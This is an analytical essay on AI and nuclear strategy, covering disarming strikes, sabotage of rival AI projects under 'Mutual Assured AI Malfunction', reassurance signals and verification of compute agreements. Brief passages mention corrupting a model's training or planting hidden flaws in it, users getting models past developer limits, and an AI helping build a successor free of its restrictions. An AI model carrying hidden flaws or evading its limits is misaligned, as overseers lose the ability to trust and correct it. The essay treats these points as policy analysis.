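A defender can make a perfect strike less likely by adding targets. If the attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each target, the chance of destroying all of them falls to about 0.2 per cent when there are 600. Empty silos help too if the attacker can't tell which ones hold missiles.

Real failures would be correlated. A software error could send many missiles to the wrong place, or one type of camouflage could fool every satellite. In an extreme case, the whole system works 99 per cent of the time and fails completely the other 1 per cent. Each target still has a 0.99 chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 300 rises from 5 to 99 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance that all of them survive. Correlated failures can thus make a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. They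 are also harder to discover in advance, because testing the system on one dummy silo at a time would not reveal a flaw that appeared only in the full attack.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal would leave the attacker open to terrible damage. China would have 31 warheads left, on SIPRI's count, and Russia would have about 220 of its 4,400. Kristensen and Korda think most of China's newer long-range warheads have yields of several hundred kilotons, many times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

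China might not be able to use all 31. It keeps most of its warheads in storage, and SIPRI estimates that perhaps 34 were deployed in January 2026. An attack on the stores could leave some launchers with nothing to fire. But surviving warheads would tend to come in groups, because each Chinese submarine can carry twelve missiles. Two submarines that escaped fully armed would have 24 warheads.

### Finding what is hidden

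Submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy describes searching tens of millions of square miles of ocean for vessels so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. Seawater blocks radar, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the attacker would have to locate every submarine at the same time.

Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space. Radar satellites can, in some conditions, detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers can detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could follow submarines, because they are small, carry little power and cannot easily send messages through water. Watching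 the submarines would take so many sensors that engineers would first need better batteries and smaller electronics.

Pimpale expects AI to help design that equipment, while Horowitz considers systems built for specific tasks and deliberately excludes AGI. Horowitz's doubts are therefore strong evidence against a sudden breakthrough from today's pattern recognition, but weaker evidence about AI that could do most engineering.

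Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, and AI is good at spotting objects in satellite images. Horowitz points out that an attacker who finds a launcher still has to send its location to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 300 square kilometres. The attacker would therefore have to keep watching the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight. Lalwani notes that defenders can respond with netting, tunnels and dummy vehicles, and in a crisis they could shoot down satellites.

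The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that AI would help those who hide as well as those who search. For example, underwater drones could imitate a submarine's sound, and software could insert false images into a satellite feed. In this account, a lead in finding weapons may be brief and hard for either side to measure.

Surprise would make the attacker's task much easier. Pimpale observes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. But a defender that suspected an attack could send out more launchers and submarines, even without AI as good as the attacker's.

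### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to hit every target. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If China fired 31 surviving warheads and the interceptors worked independently, about eleven warheads would get through on average, even without decoys. The United States would need roughly seven interceptors per warhead, or 217 in total, for a nine in ten chance of stopping them all.

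Building more interceptors has so far been a losing strategy because of the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a given amount of spending by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would gain the advantage. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

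The argument depends on very large savings. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent, and production and launches for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated all spending except production and launches, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would require production to become much cheaper as well. Pimpale thinks this is plausible because many parts cost far more than their materials. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

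The savings would also have to be limited to one side. A rival with similar AI could build cheaper missiles, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect decoys to remain cheaper than interceptors. Missile defence therefore favours a disarming strike only if the AI lead is large and lasting.

### Attacking the command network

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyber attack the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but the networks connecting them to the weapons may have flaws that AI could find. An attacker might only need to delay the order to retaliate long enough to destroy the remaining launchers. Pimpale also expects AI to be more useful for confusing or slowing a warning system than for taking it over.

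Rehearsing an attack on a rival's real network could start a war. Cutting off the rival's leaders also might not stop retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. Horowitz writes that most accounts agree that if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Russia reportedly still has it. A successful attack on the leadership of a state with such a system could trigger nuclear retaliation instead of preventing it.

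### How long it would take to build

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries replace their nuclear forces too slowly to keep up with faster science. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and planned to finish it in 2031, but Kristensen and Korda report a delay of about 17 months. The class is meant to serve until late in the century.

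Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold. Ten years later, Columbia-class submarines would face sensors that their designers would not have expected for a century. They offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Even a century of ordinary progress might not make submarines easy to find, since nobody knows how far physics allows detection to improve.

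The attacker would also need factories and launch sites for its satellites, rockets and interceptors. Pimpale estimates that a country would take two to five years to prepare a disarming strike once its AI lead was large enough. The American lead over China, only about half a year in early 2026, would have to widen greatly and then last for years. During that time the rival would probably notice tens of thousands of new satellites, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise its weapons, for example as data centres in space.

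Winter-Levy accepts that states could still be in danger if AI improved faster than they could adapt. A country might then be vulnerable for a year or two before its countermeasures were ready. The cheapest countermeasures, such as decoys and longer patrols, take much less time to introduce than new submarines, so a defender that recognised the problem early would have a good chance of catching up.

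### Confidence without a full test

An attacker could test many parts of its plan separately, but not whether they would all work at once against an enemy trying to survive. For example, it could check whether its satellites tracked its own submarines, or whether it had correctly predicted where a foreign submarine would return to port.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much this uncertainty matters. Let p be the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. A strike pays on average only if winning is worth more than

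(I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Suppose a state would lose 10 units of value by attacking and another 1,000 to retaliation if the attack failed. With a 95 per cent chance of success, attacking would be worthwhile only if victory were worth more than about 63 units. At 99.9 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 11. A leader who believed an AI system's forecast of near-certain success might therefore attack for a much smaller gain.

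Leaders may not trust a claim that AI has found all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Lalwani asks whether a president told this about China's weapons would be sure enough to launch hundreds of missiles. Some history supports her doubts. In 1983, a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. According to Pimpale, the United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines in that period. The United States did not attack, but moral objections and the lack of a sufficient reason for war, as well as technical doubt, may explain its restraint.

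More accurate weapons could weaken the moral objections. Pimpale argues that smaller warheads might reduce immediate deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He also thinks a leader might never have to attack, because a rival that believed itself defenceless could give in. But if the leader revealed its system to persuade the rival, it would also help the rival design countermeasures.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first country to build AGI would dominate its rivals completely, leaving them no second strike. That assumption is doubtful because it is hard to find submarines, build interceptors and trust an untested plan. On present evidence, Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Horowitz have the better case as long as AI leads last only months. Pimpale's scenario becomes more credible if one country can automate engineering, keep the results to itself for several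 years and escape notice while it builds.

Fear of losing a second-strike capability could still make nuclear war more likely. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning, which raises the danger from false alarms. Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in risky ways, such as giving it a larger role in deciding whether an attack is real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a malfunction, a human check that a fully automated system would lack.

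### Cyber attacks

A state can use AI against a nuclear-armed rival without trying to disarm it, for example in cyber attacks. These cost little more over 10,000 kilometres than over ten, so distance offers little protection. So far they have been better at causing damage than at forcing concessions. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually.

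It is hard to compel a state with cyber threats because proving that an attack would work often shows the target how to prevent it. If the United States showed China a flaw that could be used to shut down a Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers could repair the flaw. AI might overcome this problem by finding flaws faster than the target could fix them, so the attacker could reveal one and still have hundreds in reserve. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can already find such flaws. However, the same kind of model can help the target repair its own systems, so the attacker's advantage would shrink as the technology spread.

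Nuclear weapons also limit how much harm a cyber attacker can safely do. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its people or infrastructure. Cyber weapons may therefore be more useful for winning limited concessions, or weakening an army just before battle, than for making a nuclear power surrender.

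### Economic denial

A state that led in AI could refuse to supply other countries with chips, models or computing power. This would hurt most where hospitals, banks and tax offices already depended on the leader's systems, since a foreign company could switch off their access within hours. It would hurt a country that made its own much less. Each threat to cut off supply would also give other customers a reason to find another supplier, even at a higher price.

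Sanctions have worked more often when the demands were small. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, judged that about half of the attempts to obtain modest policy changes were at least partly successful, compared with about 30 per cent of attempts to replace a government or weaken an army. Cutting off supplies can also provoke the target. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil and demanded that it leave China. Japan went to war instead, partly to seize other oilfields.

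Rivals may be able to withhold goods in return. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Some car makers had to stop production, and within months the United States eased some export controls in exchange for supplies. A country that led in AI but depended on a rival's minerals or factories could lose as much from an economic contest as it gained.

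### Influence

Governments can also try to change what people in another country want, or who governs them. With AI, a government can easily write a different message for every voter, but persuading people is harder than reaching them. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 American election and found no meaningful link between seeing its posts and changes in attitudes or voting. That campaign predated today's AI, so the result provides little evidence about the most persuasive systems now available. Still, a government that relies on influence has poor control over the outcome. It might help a friendly candidate win an election, but it is unlikely to get a hostile government to hand over its missiles or close its laboratories.

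AI might aid coercion more by revealing how much a rival would concede. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it could eventually use other evidence to infer what leaders had said in private, without a spy or a leak. A state with that information would not have to guess its rival's costs of war, as states must in Fearon's model, and could demand just less than the rival would fight to keep. Its force would reach no farther, but it could get more from a nuclear-armed rival without a war.

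## Would a state that is falling behind attack first, and could the leader reassure it?

A government that fears a rival's AI could defeat nuclear deterrence could try to stop the project before finding out, by hacking a training run, sabotaging a power supply or bombing a data centre. Like the declining state in the earlier example, it would fight now because it could not trust the terms it would get later. Whether it acted would depend on what its leaders believed about AI, what they thought an attack could achieve, and whether the leading state could convince them that waiting was safe.

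### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A month later Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. They identify two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, one that overcomes even nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments are rational, care above all about survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. If the first assumption is false, losing the race is tolerable, and if the second is false, the United States has no informed rival to race against.

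If both are true, China's leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They could attack it with hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would not risk a nuclear war by retaliating in full. They might, for example, consider subjugation as bad as nuclear war and see a 50 per cent chance of it if they did nothing. An attack that halved that chance but carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war would cut their overall chance of suffering either to about a third. They would have to act before the United States finished, since by assumption nothing could stop it afterwards.

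Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race China to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would show up in electricity use and supply chains, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Chinese espionage could also erase the American lead, but preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

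Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better by holding back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They set the payoff for winning alone at only 2 because they think that even the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would have to see more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did. A government that is optimistic about controlling its AI could therefore accept their reasoning and still want to race.

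### How likely is an attack?

The trap works only on governments that hold both assumptions. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three premises and gives a rough probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The table adds some reasons for doubt.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Even superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, and many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will produce it |
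| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected data centres |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance of a world in which threats and attacks slow AI down and the United States accepts this. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of damaging attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that such attacks occur and the United States refuses to back down. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and the premises are not fully independent because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response.

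Burdette and Demelash, the RAND researchers who consider preventive war unlikely, disagree with Delaney less than it seems, because Delaney's claim also covers cyberattacks and covert sabotage. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) lists the four variables in the RAND work: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The pressure to attack is strongest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

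In early 2026, national leaders did not seem to expect a sudden shift. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. According to most reports, Chinese officials saw the competition as gradual and thought using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. By November, however, fears had grown that the leading companies were close to recursive self-improvement.

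China might also prefer to let the Americans develop the technology first. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could follow closely behind, steal what it needs and put the technology to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would damage the source of its own progress. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

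Burdette and Demelash found that a state was relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and has more force to protect its lead, while a state without it has to guess. The United States considered preventive war to preserve its atomic monopoly but did not start one. The leader may therefore be at least as dangerous as the state that is falling behind.

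### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because it might succeed and dominate them, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

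The sabotage could begin covertly, with spies learning how a project worked. Hackers or bribed employees might then corrupt a model's training so that it performed badly. If this failed, the rival could openly attack the computers or a nearby power plant, and then bomb the data centre. Delaney's version of the escalation ladder also includes assassinating researchers and, as the final step, exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the continent.

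Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Critics object that a rival would have no clear point at which to attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the United States could keep adding chips without taking a step large enough to justify a war. Delaney, drawing on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to their critics, answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it knew they would never be shot down. A rival could also begin with small attacks, which would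 show where its limits lay and leave time to negotiate.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The United States could also move its work underground or train a model across many sites. Delaney replies that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places, and that protecting it would take time and money while China caught up. China might also plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have, and the armed forces might then be afraid to use it.

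This last kind of sabotage could do more damage than bombing at less risk, but secrecy limits its value as a deterrent. A company that blamed its own engineers for a failed training run would try again. For the threat to change American policy, China would have to let the United States know it was responsible, and it would then face the retaliation it had hoped to avoid.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike early. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence about the other's laboratories. If one side reached superintelligence unnoticed, it might block its rival's attack, which gives the rival a reason to act too soon rather than too late. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states cannot trust a rival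 not to use superintelligence against them. If they are right, any alternative that relies on trust will also fail.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes delayed

States have attacked nuclear programmes, and they might attack AI projects for similar reasons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or considered doing so. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign-policy interests. All three apply to some degree to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea.

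Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and then decided against it. The United States discussed attacking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and discussed attacking North Korea's in 1994. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the border clashes of 1969. Both programmes survived, and the governments that had considered attacking them had to deal with nuclear-armed states.

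The best-known attack on a nuclear programme probably sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb more than it delayed it. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs, and that Iraq had no well-organised weapons programme at the time. The attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret, with far more money and staff. Iraq was making progress towards a bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and inspectors then dismantled what they found. By contrast, Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

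In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran restricted inspections afterwards, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium already close to weapons grade. The United States attacked Iran again in early 2026, so the delay did not settle the dispute. Any estimate of the further delay from the 2026 war is also uncertain, because it depends on material and equipment that outsiders cannot see.

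A delay could matter more in AI than it did in these cases. If the United States is half a year ahead of China, an attack that delays American work by six months removes the lead, provided China can keep working. But destroying a data centre leaves the engineers' knowledge intact, and copies of the model may survive elsewhere. The attacked country may also respond as Iraq did, by hiding its work and spending more on it.

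There is little precedent for a state bombing the projects of a nuclear-armed rival. Most of the states whose projects were attacked had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but it did so in the middle of a war, and it missed. The first attacks on large commercial data centres were also part of a war already under way, when Iran bombed Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

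### Simulated races

Some researchers use games to study AI races because no country has yet been close to superintelligence. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies in an imagined future and decide what to research, whom to trust and when to use force. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. In the games, races tended to be destabilising, and good outcomes usually required rivals to cooperate. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain.

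Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence for their argument because states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. These states felt justified in attacking when the leader was about to deploy AI that would transform the world and no treaty protected their independence.

The games are weak evidence of how likely this is. Their designers assumed that such powerful AI was possible, which is one of the points in dispute. Players who start an imaginary war put neither themselves nor their families in danger. The findings also come largely from the facilitators' impressions, and no comparison group played under different rules. The 43 games can show that people given these assumptions repeatedly reach the same conclusion as Katzke and Futerman, but not that Chinese leaders hold the assumptions.

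### Why an aggressive leader can copy a peaceful one

If fear would drive a state that is falling behind to attack, the leader might prevent this by promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their existence, even if AI made it easy to do so. Patell and Guest claim only that such restraint deserves comparison with the alternatives, not that it is the best policy.

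They distinguish four kinds of costly signal. The examples in the table come from ordinary diplomacy and war as well as from AI.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
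| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | Depositing assets with a third country |

A government can use sunk costs to show that it is willing to fight, but not that it is peaceful. Suppose that dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 30 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would spend up to 30 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 130, because it would avoid the war and gain 100 later. The aggressive leader would match any amount the restrained one would spend, so the rival learns nothing. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

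Tied hands can work without revealing which kind of leader made the promise. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking it. If the penalty is at least 100, even that leader will keep the promise. If the penalty is only 60, the leader will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, then break it and come out 40 ahead. But it is hard to find anyone who could impose a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually punish a country that breaks its promises by refusing to deal with it in future, but a country that dominated them all would need their cooperation less.

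A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. The reputation for restraint that Cebul and colleagues recommend would also have to survive that shift.

Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*. China might believe an American president's promise and still worry about what the next president will want, or what this one will want once domination becomes easy. Libya's experience gives it some reason to worry. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. America, Britain and France had all changed leaders by then, so the leaders in 2003 may have been sincere.

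### Deposits and locks

A reducible cost, such as a deposit the leader would lose if it attacked, gives the leader a material reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a large number of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. If the deposit were instead money returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait to get it back before attacking. But an aggressive United States might accept the loss of the chips, or capture them while attacking its rival. The chips would also lose value as newer ones appeared, so the United States would have to keep adding to the deposit.

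The leader might instead remove its own ability to attack, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States, for example, could build AI systems that lack the skills needed to overpower another country, or that refuse to use them for that purpose. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. At present this would be only a signal, not a guarantee, because users can still get models to do things their developers have forbidden.

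Even an AI that reliably refused to design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or materials that human engineers could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. The United States could require every generation to pass the restriction on to the next, but then people might be unable to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong. China would also need to verify that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere. Any agreement on AI would have the same verification problem.

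Weapons could have similar limits. A missile might disable itself if it entered a particular country's airspace. This is easier to build than a weapon that fires only in response to aggression, because the missile only has to detect its location. Determining who started a war is much harder, and both sides would have a motive to deceive the system. The restriction would offer little reassurance unless it covered most of the arsenal.

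Patell and Guest also consider penalties that take effect automatically, such as cutting the power to military data centres after a first strike. They compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Even an automatic penalty can therefore depend on governments to carry it out.

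More conventional steps would be easier to take. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, and the Pentagon could give more legislators access to secret programmes for AI-derived weapons. Such rules would slow down any surprise attack and make it more embarrassing. They might also alarm China, which could reasonably wonder why the United States thought it needed them. Patell and Guest admit that no single measure is likely to be enough, and that their more ambitious ideas go far beyond what the United States would currently accept.

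### How uncertainty helps

All this assumes the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Real governments would have doubts, and Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance much easier. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if it were dominated, and 30 if it fought a preventive war that removed the danger. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it will wait only if it thinks the chance of the Americans using that advantage aggressively is below 15 per cent. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain it if so. It will then wait as long as it puts the chance of aggression below 60 per cent, and a modest signal might be enough to reassure it.

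If the rival expects to catch up in five years, the promise would also need to make it feel safe only until then.

Sarah Kreps, in a chapter in the same collection as Mueller's, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. The two arguments mostly concern different doubts. A rival has a reason to wait if it doubts whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. If it accepts that AI can, but does not know how close the leader is, it may attack a project that is years from success. More openness would reduce doubt about how close the leader is, but if the leader's progress were alarming, it could also reduce the doubt about AI's power that gives a rival reason to wait.

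Uncertainty may therefore reassure the rival only temporarily. In the example, if AI improved until the rival was sure the United States would gain an advantage, the highest chance of American aggression it would tolerate would fall from 60 per cent to 15. The United States would then need its strongest assurances just when it had the most to gain from breaking them. This favours setting up the more demanding arrangements early, while both sides still doubt that they will matter.

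### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which would reassure the country whose laboratories might be attacked. Patell and Guest mainly discuss a promise not to use AI to destroy a rival's independence, which would reassure the country that might want to attack those laboratories. A stable arrangement would probably need both promises, and Mazarr does also want the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint.

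Mazarr accepts that promises are not enough when states distrust each other, so he adds better intelligence about rivals' progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and stronger protection against attacks and accidents. He is more optimistic than Hendrycks and colleagues because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. No single moment would then give one country power over all the rest. If he is wrong, his plan would offer much less to a country that suddenly finds itself far behind.

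His plan would centre on protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter attacks by making the American AI industry able to survive them, as they propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Spare data centres, backup power and good computer security would reduce what an attacker could gain. Mueller warns in his earlier chapter that a defender pays most of these costs in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Some attacks are also so cheap that a rival might try them even with a small chance of success.

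Supporters of MAIM want nearly the reverse. Delaney points out that it works better if data centres stay in remote places with imperfect security, so that rivals can see and disrupt them without killing many people. Resilience protects an American project from China, but it also removes one of China's ways to stop a project it fears. If construction takes several years, China might be tempted to attack before it is finished. The United States could reduce that temptation by offering its assurances before it finished protecting its data centres.

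## Could rivals reach an agreement that holds?

A state that relies on a stronger rival's restraint takes most of the risk. An agreement could limit both sides and let each check that the other is complying. Governments have seldom reached such agreements on weapons, partly because checking can also be dangerous.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that each spend 100 on weapons may be no safer than if each had spent 50, so both would gain from a deal to spend less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that such deals are uncommon because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show a rival how to defeat the country being inspected. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to catch cheating but not enough to endanger the inspected country.

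Suppose a country promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in its tunnels. Its rival cannot confirm the number without visiting the tunnels, and could use what it learned there to destroy the missiles in a surprise attack. A navy, by contrast, could count its rival's battleships without learning how to sink them.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had good reason to fear inspection. American intelligence used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on the security services protecting Saddam Hussein, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

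Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. If both use it widely, an inspector will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and both armies and businesses use it widely.

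### What an inspector could see

A data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips it runs, but neither electricity use nor satellite images reveal what the chips are doing. The same chips could search for new medicines or train a model to attack a power grid.

| What an agreement might limit | How a rival could check it today | What the check could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Little that rivals cannot already see |
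| Number of advanced chips | Factory and customs records, site visits | Where the chips are and how the sites are laid out |
| What the chips compute | Mostly with the owner's cooperation | Training methods, customers' data and military work |
| New algorithms | Publications and spying | The algorithm itself |

A thorough inspection of a rival's AI could help the inspecting country catch up. An engineer who saw how the rival trained its best model could remember the method and use it at home. A tour of the data center would also show a saboteur where the power and cooling lines run.

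An agreement that limited only what outsiders can count, such as chips, would work less well each year. Sytsma used an estimate that better software doubles what a chip can do every six months. At that rate, a country that kept to a fixed number of chips could do sixteen times as much with them after two years.

Openness about progress can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grew as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. Ideally, an inspection would therefore confirm that both sides were within the limits without showing how far each had got.

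### Checking without seeing everything

Yonadav Shavit proposed one such method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The owner would later describe the whole training run, and an inspector would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. The inspector would need access to some of the owner's code and data, perhaps in a building that both sides guarded.

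Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a second processor in with each AI chip to verify what the chip has done, or to block what the rules forbid. The second processor might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing what the run was for.

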